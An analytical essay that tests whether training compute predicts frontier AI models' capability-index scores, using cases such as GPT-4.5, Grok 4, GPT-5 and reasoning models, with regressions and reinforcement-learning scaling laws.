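The best fit with separate terms for compute and date adds 11 points per tenfold increase in compute and 7 points a year. It misses each of the four scores by only 2 points. If the pattern continues, a model trained with 10²⁸ FLOP in 2027 would score 198, but the fit predicts 180. A third term, compute multiplied by date, would fix this by letting the slope change over time, provided there were enough data to estimate it.

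Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, nearly five orders of magnitude beyond their largest Transformers, which used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the usual formula. They estimate a 3,360-fold total saving, but changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way moves it to between 485-fold and 35,860-fold, even when they hold the curves fixed at a point they measured. The scale-dependent changes still account for most of the saving at both ends of that range.

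The result is also weaker evidence about current models than it seems. The Transformer replaced the LSTM years before 2023, and the better balance between model size and training data dates from 2022, so nearly all the models in a fit that starts in 2023 already use Transformers, and many use the better balance. The gains from later improvements could also depend on scale, but the study stops at 2023 and doesn't test data selection or reinforcement learning. Ho and colleagues had too few models to test for scale dependence with benchmark scores.

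The choice of baseline can make old algorithmic changes look like ongoing progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design. The methods appear to improve by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a constant factor of 2, which means no progress. A date term fitted to data that go back to LSTMs would therefore project future gains from a change that developers made long ago.

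Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest post by a University of Chicago team, also supports the idea that algorithmic progress depends on compute. Its survey found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* likewise classifies many past improvements in pretraining loss as larger at larger scale.

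*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) goes further and says that Gundlach and colleagues show "conclusively" that the usual model, in which better methods multiply compute by the same factor at every scale, is wrong. That claim is too strong for an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude, but the paper offers a useful extreme alternative. In the usual model, capability is A × T, where A is the quality of methods and T is compute. In the alternative it is min(A, T) × T, so better methods help only while there is enough compute to use them.

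Suppose one model multiplies algorithmic efficiency (A) by training compute (T), while another ignores A and squares T. If A and T have always risen together, from 10 to 100, both models give 100 at the start and 10,000 at the end, so no amount of data from that path can distinguish them. If compute then stays at 100 while A rises to 1,000, the first model gives 100,000 and the second still gives 10,000.

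### Compute and date among the largest models

The twelve models above 10²⁵ FLOP with known ECI scores let us try the regression directly at the top of the range.

| Fit to the twelve models | ECI points per tenfold compute | ECI points a year | Typical scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 8.8 | – | 8.1 |
| Date only | – | 11.1 | 4.9 |
| Compute and date | 3.1 | 10.0 | 4.9 |

Once the fit includes release date, adding compute barely reduces the scatter, so date accounts for most of what compute seemed to explain. Date also predicted more accurately than compute on both two-step routes in the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues.

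This result doesn't show that compute hardly matters for these models, because the 95% interval for its slope, about −3 to 10, includes both zero and the within-family value of 9. Errors in the compute figures, some of which could be off by a factor of 30, also pull the slope towards zero. Taken literally, the two coefficients would mean that developers need nearly 2,000 times less compute each year for the same performance, far beyond even MIRI's estimate.

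Fixing the compute slope at the within-family value instead gives a gain of 7.7 points a year. That is equivalent to cutting the compute needed by a factor of nearly 7 each year, which is close to Ho and colleagues' result. Their data overlap with this table, so the agreement is weak support. The estimate depends mostly on the slope a researcher takes from outside the fit.

Among all twelve models, the correlation between log compute and date is only 0.46, because some developers kept releasing models just above 10²⁵ FLOP after others had moved far past it. Among the six that set a new compute record within this group, it is 0.86. In a regression on both variables, a correlation of r multiplies the standard error of each coefficient by 1 / √(1 − r²), which is 1.1 for the full group and 2.0 for the record-setters. The main obstacles for the full group are therefore the small sample and the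 rough compute figures. Looking only at the record-setters adds a third obstacle, the strong correlation between compute and date.

Many small models use new methods, but almost no very large models use old ones, because no developer wants to use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model with outdated methods. This makes it hard to separate the effect of model size from that of release date.

A developer could get most of the information from four runs, training an old and a new recipe at both a small and a large budget, as in the invented table above. The gains there are 18 and 10 points, and the difference between them shows whether the new methods help large models more. If each score were typically off by 1 point, that difference of 8 would be off by about 2, so four runs would be enough to detect an effect of that size. The large budget could be one or two orders of magnitude below the frontier, but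 the result would then have to be extrapolated to the frontier.

Outsiders can't run this experiment. Whitfill suggests looking instead for an event that changes how much compute a developer uses but not how good its methods are. A delayed chip shipment might qualify, if the developer then used the same training recipe with less compute. Outsiders would still need to know how much compute the run used.

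## What happened when models much larger than GPT-4 were released?

Between February and July 2025, xAI and OpenAI released three models that each used around 20 times as much training compute as GPT-4. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5, which used much less compute than any of the three and outscored them all. These four releases are the closest thing outsiders have to a controlled experiment at this scale. The three big models improved on GPT-4 by at least as much as would be expected from their extra compute alone, but other developers were getting similar gains with far less compute.

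| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Accurate within a factor of | Compute relative to GPT-4 | ECI (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 10 | 1 | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) |
| GPT-4.5 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 10 | 18 | 137.6 (134.9–139.4) |
| Grok 3 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 10 | 17 | 139.1 (136.4–140.3) |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 30 | 24 | 146.9 (145.3–148.5) |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 30 | 3 | 150.0 (fixed) |

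(The scores come from Epoch AI's September 2026 data, so some differ by a few tenths of a point from the twelve-model table above.)

To predict these scores, a researcher can start from an older model, add 9 ECI points for every tenfold increase in compute, and add 7 points for every year of better methods. Those are roughly the gains that Ho and colleagues estimated. Starting from GPT-4, the prediction for GPT-4.5 is 126.2 + 9 × 1.26 + 7 × 1.96 = 151. The result depends heavily on which older model the researcher picks:

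| Model | Actual ECI | Predicted from GPT-4 | Predicted from Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 137.6 | 151 | 142 |
| Grok 3 | 139.1 | 151 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | 146.9 | 155 | 146 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 147 | 138 |

The three big models fall 8 to 14 points short of predictions based on GPT-4, but land within 5 points of predictions based on Llama 3.1 405B. GPT-4 is probably the worse starting point, because it was far ahead of other models when it came out. Predictions based on it are 9 points too high for Llama 3.1 405B. With either starting point, GPT-5 scores about 16 points higher relative to its prediction than GPT-4.5 does.

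### GPT-4.5 and the claim that scaling had stalled

GPT-4.5 is the clearest test of pretraining among the four models, because OpenAI presented it as a step in scaling up pretraining and it doesn't write out long chains of thought before answering.

Its compute is also better documented than the factor of 10 in the table suggests. The figure in Epoch AI's 2025 list, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, was inferred from benchmark scores, so it can't help test whether compute predicts capabilities. But in a separate study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. That estimate is based partly on satellite imagery of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 30% utilization, the smallest cluster and shortest run give 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and at 50% the largest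 and longest give 7 × 10²⁶. The newer estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁶ is well inside that range, and the figure inferred from scores is below it.

Epoch AI's 2025 method estimated how much compute a model at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family would need to get GPT-4.5's scores. If OpenAI used 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that is six times the estimate. When Epoch AI tried the method on models with known compute, 90% of the errors were below a factor of 5, so GPT-4.5 would have done worse than the method predicts. However, none of the models with known compute had used more than 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

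Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. On the day of its release the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Hot take*, called it "mostly a nothing burger" and took it as confirmation of his prediction that pure scaling would hit a wall, or at least reach massively diminishing returns. He put Grok 3 in the same category. He also argued that GPT-4.5 was barely better than the latest Claude on some measures. The ECI scores partly support this. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 134.3, only 3 points below GPT-4.5, and the intervals overlap.

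The opposing view is that GPT-4.5 improved as much as its compute implied, and that people were comparing it with the wrong models. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a post by the blogger tmychow, used Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models as a natural experiment in pretraining. The models range from 1 to 405 billion parameters and were released within eight months, so methods had little time to improve. The post fitted benchmark scores to pretraining compute and extrapolated to a model with ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the trend. The post argues that GPT-4.5 looked weak because two years of other releases, including reasoning models, separated it from GPT-4. At launch, GPT-4.5 was only slightly better than GPT-4o and did worse than o3-mini, which was 50 times cheaper.

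The ECI gives the same result. A straight line through the three Llama 3.1 models predicts 138.0 for a model with 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and GPT-4.5 scored 137.6. A line through only the two larger Llama models is flatter and predicts 133. Both lines extrapolate a full order of magnitude from two or three points, so the close match is only weak evidence. This comparison also uses Meta's training recipe as the standard for OpenAI's. That may be fair, since OpenAI was probably pretraining GPT-4.5 at about the time Llama 3.1 came out, but it sets a lower bar than Epoch AI's method, which also used more efficient models.

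A second argument for GPT-4.5 is that it kept up with the usual rate of progress. Its ECI was 11.4 points higher than that of GPT-4, released just under two years earlier. That is a gain of 5.8 points a year, close to the 6 points a year that Epoch AI finds for the best non-reasoning models. But this match provides almost no evidence, because GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 are the first and last of the ten models in that trend, and any line through the ten has to pass near both.

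Leaving GPT-4.5 out of the trend is a fairer test. The other nine models' scores rise by 5.8 points a year, which gives a predicted score of 134.9 at GPT-4.5's release date. GPT-4.5 beat that by 2.7 points, a small lead for so much compute. In September 2025 Epoch AI noted that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. The other models in the trend had therefore made most of the same progress without using much more compute.

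The trend isn't very straight, either. Claude 3 Opus, released almost a year after GPT-4, scored only 0.3 points higher. The remaining 11 points came in the next twelve months, mostly from models released before GPT-4.5.

DeepSeek-V3 is the hardest comparison for defenders of scaling to explain. It came out two months before GPT-4.5, used about a hundredth of the compute and scored 133.1. At 9 points per order of magnitude of compute, GPT-4.5 should have scored 18 points higher, but it scored only 4.5 points higher. Some of that shortfall reflects timing, because OpenAI had probably finished pretraining GPT-4.5 several months before DeepSeek released its model. At Ho and colleagues' rate, a few months of better methods would add perhaps 3 points, which leaves most of the shortfall unexplained. The index's emphasis on mathematics and coding may also favor small models with well-chosen training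 data.

Marcus was wrong about a wall, if a wall means that more compute stopped helping. GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by about as much as models in the same family usually do when their compute goes up 18-fold. His weaker claim of diminishing returns is true, but the scaling laws had always implied it. The news in early 2025 was that OpenAI could gain the same number of points in other ways with far fewer resources.

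Expectations were also too high for the size of the increase in compute. OpenAI had used about 67 times as much compute for GPT-4 as for GPT-3, and an 18-fold increase is only about two-thirds as large on a log scale.

### Grok 3 and Grok 4

Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data with a training compute estimate above 10²⁶ FLOP. In 2025 Epoch estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ and graded the figure as high-precision. Its newer estimate is 3.5 × 10²⁶, with a much wider margin of a factor of 10 in either direction. Both figures are close to GPT-4.5's, and the two models, released by rival developers in the same month, also scored nearly the same, with 139.1 for Grok 3 and 137.6 for GPT-4.5. Among the largest models, this pair is the best evidence for predicting capabilities from compute.

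Grok 4 improved on Grok 3 by more than its training compute would predict. xAI used only about 1.4 times as much compute as for Grok 3, which should have raised the score by 1.4 points, and five months of better methods should have added another 3. The actual gain was 7.8 points, probably because xAI did far more reinforcement learning on Grok 4, which raises scores on reasoning tasks without a matching increase in total compute.

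It is harder to say whether Grok 4 was good for its size. Transformer reports that experts did not judge it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and quotes Andrew Lohn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who thinks xAI "tried to brute force their way to a result." The ECI results are a little more favorable. Grok 4 scored 3.9 points above Claude Opus 4, and their intervals don't overlap. Epoch AI's 2025 list put Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a third of Grok 4's compute, a difference that would predict a lead of 4.7 points. But the list marked that figure as speculative, and Epoch AI's newer table gives no figure for Opus 4.

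Grok 4's training compute is also uncertain. Transformer mentions a claim, which it considers dubious, that xAI may have finished a 10²⁷ FLOP run, as well as other estimates closer to 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Could the reversals be estimation errors?

Several models near the top scored higher than others that had used more compute. Each reversal could come from an error in the scores or in the compute estimates. The compute estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 both have 90% intervals of a factor of 10 either way. If their errors are independent and normally distributed on a log scale, each has a standard deviation of 0.61 orders of magnitude, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.86. GPT-4.5's estimate is higher by 1.06 orders of magnitude, or 1.23 standard deviations, which leaves an 11% chance that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more compute.

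| Higher scorer | Model with more compute | Ratio of compute | Lead in ECI points | Chance that the compute order is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | GPT-4.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 48% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.5 | 12 | 4.2 | 11% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Grok 3 | 11 | 2.7 | 12% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4.5 | 6 | 12.4 | 24% |
| GPT-5 | Grok 3 | 5 | 10.9 | 25% |
| GPT-5 | Grok 4 | 8 | 3.1 | 25% |

The first row is noise. The intervals for the two scores overlap, and nobody outside the companies knows which model used more compute.

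The two rows with Claude 3.7 Sonnet are more reliable than their percentages suggest. According to a note that Willison (2025) posted, Anthropic said the model would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Even the lowest estimate for GPT-4.5's hardware comes to about 10²⁶ FLOP, so the order by compute is almost certainly right. The scores are closer, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval (139.7–143.1) just above GPT-4.5's and overlapping Grok 3's by about half a point.

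GPT-5's compute estimate is the least certain, but an error in it could not explain GPT-5's 12-point lead over GPT-4.5. Five months of better methods explain about 3 of those points. For compute to explain the other 9, OpenAI would have had to train GPT-5 with ten times as much as GPT-4.5, or about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Transformer quotes an estimate by Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, that a run of just 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 GPUs OpenAI had at the start of 2025. By that estimate, a run four times that size would have needed more GPUs than OpenAI had.

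GPT-5's lead over Grok 4 is only 3 points and could reflect errors in the compute estimates. Training compute would account for it if GPT-5 used about twice as much as Grok 4, and the estimates are too rough to rule that out.

### Why GPT-5 was smaller

OpenAI had previously increased training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation of GPT, but GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new reinforcement learning techniques that made post-training compute much more useful. Tripling it then helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. Until late 2024, developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, so tripling post-training compute added little to the total.

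Epoch AI illustrates this with round numbers. A developer that would otherwise spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could use the new techniques to get the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same post-training, cutting the cost of the final run to about a ninth. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark.

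That explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the same techniques to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI argues that it didn't have time. Reinforcement learning takes longer and uses more compute on a larger model, because the model has to attempt each task many times. It also requires many experiments and good training tasks, which take time to build. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead on coding, and people had been expecting something called GPT-5 since 2023. According to Transformer, You believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

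These figures are Epoch AI's outside estimates and cover only the final training run. Once experiments are included, OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and projects $9 billion for 2025.

GPT-5 was still a big improvement on GPT-4. Epoch AI found that GPT-4's METR time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. Estimated training compute rose 67-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 but only about threefold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Extrapolating from the first step would therefore have greatly overestimated the compute needed for the second.

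### What Epoch AI expected of GPT-6

Epoch AI didn't expect the saving to last. By one estimate it cites, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would reach 10% after four months and 100% after eight. Scaling up post-training further would then add a lot to total compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, though it said this might not happen if, for example, good pretraining data or reinforcement learning tasks were in short supply.

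OpenAI was also short of chips. You told Transformer that using around half its GPUs for three months on one run "would be pretty irresponsible", because the company also needed them for experiments and for serving customers. He did not expect a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, and the prediction about its size seems to have been right. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI called it the company's largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says it was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Asked whether Astra was newly pretrained and how large it was, he declined to give details. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified the chips as Grace Blackwell,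 according to *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (PC Gamer, 2026).

Each of these chips can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 100,000 of them would have done roughly 6 × 10²⁶ to 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP at normal utilization if the run lasted as long as Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5's did. The duration is a guess, so the true figure could easily be outside that range.

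Taking 10²⁷ FLOP as the middle estimate of Astra's training compute, the line through the twelve models above 10²⁵ FLOP predicts an ECI of 147, but Astra scored 166. Adding 7 points a year for better methods, as in the earlier predictions, gives 166 when starting from GPT-4 and 157 when starting from Llama 3.1 405B. Doubling or halving the compute changes either prediction by less than 3 points, so the starting point matters more. Starting from GPT-4 gives the more accurate prediction for Astra, although it gave predictions that were too high for the three big models of 2025.

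The exact match doesn't show that pretraining has returned to its earlier trend. OpenAI hasn't said how it divided Astra's compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and Brockman told Stratechery that much of the compute went into safety and alignment work. You's expectation for 2027 may still hold, since it was about pretraining alone.

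## Did reasoning models break the relation between training compute and scores?

Reasoning models score far higher than their training compute predicts, because in 2024 and 2025 reinforcement learning improved them a lot while adding little to total compute. Among large models that don't write out long chains of thought, scores still track training compute fairly well. Epoch AI has shown that progress sped up around when reasoning models arrived, but it measured progress over time rather than against compute.

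### How reinforcement learning raises scores cheaply

In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a model attempts the same problem several times, a program marks each answer right or wrong, and training makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, had a model make 16 attempts at each problem and compared each attempt's reward with the average. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every attempt counts as zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs a pretrained model that already solves some of the problems some of the time.

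The reward depends only on the final answer, so if writing out more steps or checking the work helps, the model learns to write longer answers. Khatri and colleagues had to cap the reasoning at 12,288 tokens to keep answers from growing too long.

Reinforcement learning can use little compute. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, each with 512 problems, 16 attempts per problem and at most 16,384 tokens per attempt, or at most 2.7 × 10¹⁰ tokens in total. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes another six, so the run used at most about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Microsoft used about 280 times as much to pretrain Phi-4, which has the same number of parameters.

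### From GPT-4o to o1

Epoch AI illustrates the effect by comparing GPT-4o with o1-high, which is o1 set to think for longer. It thinks the reinforcement learning for o1 probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Across models, Denain found that scores rose with each tenfold increase in compute by 12 points on GPQA Diamond and 17 on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in MATH. The table compares o1-high's gains over GPT-4o with these slopes.

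| Benchmark | GPT-4o | o1-high | Gain in points | Gain predicted from 10% more compute | Increase in compute that would predict the actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 48% | 77% | 29 | 0.5 | about 260 times |
| MATH Level 5 | 50% | 95% | 45 | 0.7 | about 440 times |

The comparison between o1 and GPT-4o relies on a guess, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because OpenAI hasn't confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o or said how much compute it added. DeepSeek's R1 is a cleaner case because it is known to be built on DeepSeek-V3. R1 came out 25 days after V3 and scored 6.6 ECI points higher.

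The two benchmarks also overstate o1's general improvement, since this kind of training works best on math and science questions with definite answers. On the ECI, o1 scored 14 points above the first GPT-4o. Seven months of better methods, at 7 points a year, would account for about 4 of those points. At the within-family rate of 9 points per order of magnitude of compute, the other 10 correspond to roughly a twelvefold increase, which is still far more than 10% but much less than 260 times.

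Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's gain to an algorithmic innovation rather than to much more training compute. Better methods always make scores harder to predict from training compute, and on this account o1 is an extreme case. It differs from other improvements in that the gain came all at once and some of the compute moved from training to answering.

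### Epoch AI's test for an acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, asked whether progress had sped up, using four measures:

| Measure | What it covers | Earliest fit used models up to | Acceleration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | many benchmarks | June 2024 | yes |
| METR's 50% time horizon, as a logarithm | mostly software tasks | January 2024 | yes |
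| Mathematics index | MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, a mock AIME and contest results from MathArena | September 2024 | yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | unusual machine-learning tasks | January 2025 | no |

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. Three were a straight line, a pair of lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a line that could bend at a date chosen by the fit. The other five accelerate smoothly, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic upturn, through quadratic, power-law and exponential curves, to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

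Epoch AI ranked the curves with a backtest:

1. Fit each curve to the models released up to the cutoff in the table.
2. Predict the models from the following six months and record the RMSE.
3. Add the next model to the fit and repeat until the data run out.
4. Average each curve's errors.

It also measured errors over 3, 9 and 12 months and for the next model only, but chose six months in advance as the main test. It then dropped single models, or blocks of 10% of the data, to see whether the ranking changed. Finally, it reached the same conclusions when it repeated the whole analysis with four versions of each dataset, such as only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

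The two separate lines predicted best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the study is strong evidence of acceleration but weaker evidence about its exact shape.

On WeirdML, by contrast, a single straight line predicted scores best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't used reinforcement learning to train models for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The exception still matters because the other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers. Epoch AI warns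 that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

The eight curves relate scores to dates, not to compute, so the study can show that progress became faster but not that compute became a worse predictor. Within the same few months, developers started doing more reinforcement learning, letting models produce reasoning tokens, and using more inference compute (the compute a model uses to answer a question). Splitting the models by type can't separate the effects of these changes.

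The split is also easier to make in hindsight. Nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models before OpenAI released the first one in September 2024, so a forecaster that summer would have extrapolated the old line and mispredicted the new models' scores.

### Fourteen points a year against six

Epoch AI later repeated the ECI analysis with data up to September 2026. The trend line through the 13 record-setting reasoning models rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the 10 record-setting non-reasoning models. The reasoning line starts 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line in September 2024. Extending the non-reasoning line to August 2025 gives a score of about 138, while GPT-5 scored 150.

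The contrast depends a lot on GPT-4, the first model on the slower line. A line through the other nine non-reasoning models, from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises by about 11 points a year. Starting there makes the line steeper, since it leaves out the year in which no model clearly beat GPT-4. But the slope still suggests that non-reasoning models were already improving quickly before o1.

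An earlier Epoch AI analysis supports the same conclusion. The faster ECI growth it found began in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. With so few records a year, a fitted break date can easily be off by some months, but crediting reasoning models with the whole acceleration would be a stretch.

By the autumn of 2026, new models were on or above the faster line. Epoch AI extrapolated that line from models released up to June 2026 and gave a 90% interval for the next record-setter. The prediction for 3 September was 165.3 (162.0–170.8), and GPT-6 Astra scored 166. The prediction for 12 November was 168.0 (164.5–174.1), and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, just inside the top of the interval. One such score isn't enough to show a second acceleration, particularly as Epoch AI changed how it fits the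 index in the same month.

### The compute curve with reasoning models taken out

The twelve models above 10²⁵ FLOP allow a rough test against compute itself. Epoch AI's rule counts Claude 3.7 Sonnet and every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, which leaves seven non-reasoning models. A line through those seven rises 9.6 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, close to the 9 points that Ho and colleagues found within families. The typical scatter around it is 2.2 points, compared with 8.1 for a line through all twelve. Here is how the other five compare with that line:

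| Model | Actual ECI | Predicted by the non-reasoning line | Difference | Expected from later release, at 7 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | 128.6 | +13.2 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 139.1 | 138.4 | +0.7 | 6 |
| Grok 4 | 147.1 | 139.9 | +7.2 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 131.5 | +18.5 | 8 |
| Qwen3-Max | 144.2 | 125.4 | +18.8 | 9 |

Three of the five models grouped as reasoning models scored 8 to 10 points above what compute and date together would predict. Grok 3 scored like a non-reasoning model. For simplicity, the rule still groups it with the reasoning models, because Epoch AI's table dates it to April 2025, after GPT-4.5. Grok 4 had no advantage after accounting for its later release, even though xAI did far more reinforcement learning on it.

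GPT-4.5 largely determines the slope of the seven-model line, with a leverage of 0.9. The other six models span barely half an order of magnitude in training compute, and a line through them alone would overpredict GPT-4.5 by 11 points. So the test can't establish that the old relation was exact, but it does show that the large prediction errors are concentrated in models with long reasoning and moderate compute.

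A line fitted to only the four clear reasoning models rises 2.6 points per tenfold increase in compute, but its slope is too uncertain to show whether their scores rise or fall with compute (95% interval about −12 to 17).

### Is there a new scaling law?

If scores rose predictably with the compute spent on reinforcement learning, a forecaster could add that as a second term. Khatri and colleagues looked for such a law, using over 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. They fitted this curve to the share of held-out problems that a model solves:

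score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B is the steepness. The main run trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated to 100,000 closely matched the continued run. A run on Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, also followed its curve from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours.

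This is good forecasting, but it covers only a doubling of compute, or 0.3 orders of magnitude. Developers forecasting from smaller pretraining runs usually need to extrapolate by two or more. The held-out test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. In runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while the score on the test problems kept rising.

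The ceiling also depends on the training recipe. Using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%, while three runs of the same recipe differed by only about 2 points. Scout did better than the smaller model while using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A scaling law based only on reinforcement learning compute would therefore miss the effects of the recipe and the quality of the pretrained model.

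Other researchers use a simpler rule, in which each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds the same number of points. Cheng and colleagues say Meta reported this pattern for Muse Spark. The rule gives a straight line on a logarithmic compute scale, which is hard to tell apart from the S-curve early in a run. In this invented example, the starting score is 20%, the ceiling is 60%, B is 1, and the straight line touches the S-curve at 10,000 GPU-hours.

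| GPU-hours | S-curve | Straight line in log compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.3% | 33.1% |
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 20,000 | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| 40,000 | 52.0% | 53.9% |
| 80,000 | 55.6% | 60.8% |
| 160,000 | 57.6% | 67.7% |

Between 5,000 and 20,000 GPU-hours the curves differ by at most 0.3 points. By 80,000 the straight line has passed the ceiling.

Cheng and colleagues found this problem in real models. They trained one copy of a model on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of each run, then continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. Both curves fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, the mathematics-only run stayed close to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Neither curve was right for both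 runs, although they differed only in the coding problems, about a tenth of the mixed run's training set.

Their forecasts were reliable on mathematics benchmarks but much less reliable on coding and planning. Training on mathematics also moved scores on many other tasks in opposite directions for Qwen and Gemma, the two model families they tried. More reinforcement learning compute can therefore lower a score, which rarely happens with more pretraining. Their theoretical analysis derives both curves as approximations that are accurate only over a limited stretch of training, so it gives no reason to expect either to hold over several orders of magnitude.

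### What a gain from reinforcement learning costs

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3 to estimate how much reinforcement learning compute it takes to raise scores. On AIME, a hundredfold increase in o1's reinforcement learning compute raised its score from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in the compute it used for each answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The second gain is twice as large in log-odds (2.8 versus 1.4), so reinforcement learning compute has to grow by twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain. Going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much.

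Ord combines this with earlier estimates that 1,000 times as much inference compute is worth about 100 times as much pretraining compute. He finds that reinforcement learning compute must increase a millionfold to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. By that ratio, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute is worth about 2.2 times as much pretraining compute, or 3 ECI points at the within-family rate.

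Even when each increase in compute brings such a small gain, scaling up reinforcement learning can be worthwhile if it starts from a tiny amount. The table shows a developer that keeps pretraining compute fixed and increases reinforcement learning compute tenfold at each step.

| Reinforcement learning compute relative to pretraining | Total training compute relative to pretraining | Gain predicted from the total | Gain at Ord's exchange rate |
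|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | – | – |
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.3 points | 3 points |
| 100% | 2 | 2.3 points | 3 points |
| 1,000% | 11 | 6.7 points | 3 points |

If Ord is right, a curve based on total compute would underpredict a model's scores when reinforcement learning uses 10% as much compute as pretraining, come close at 100% and overpredict them at 1,000%.

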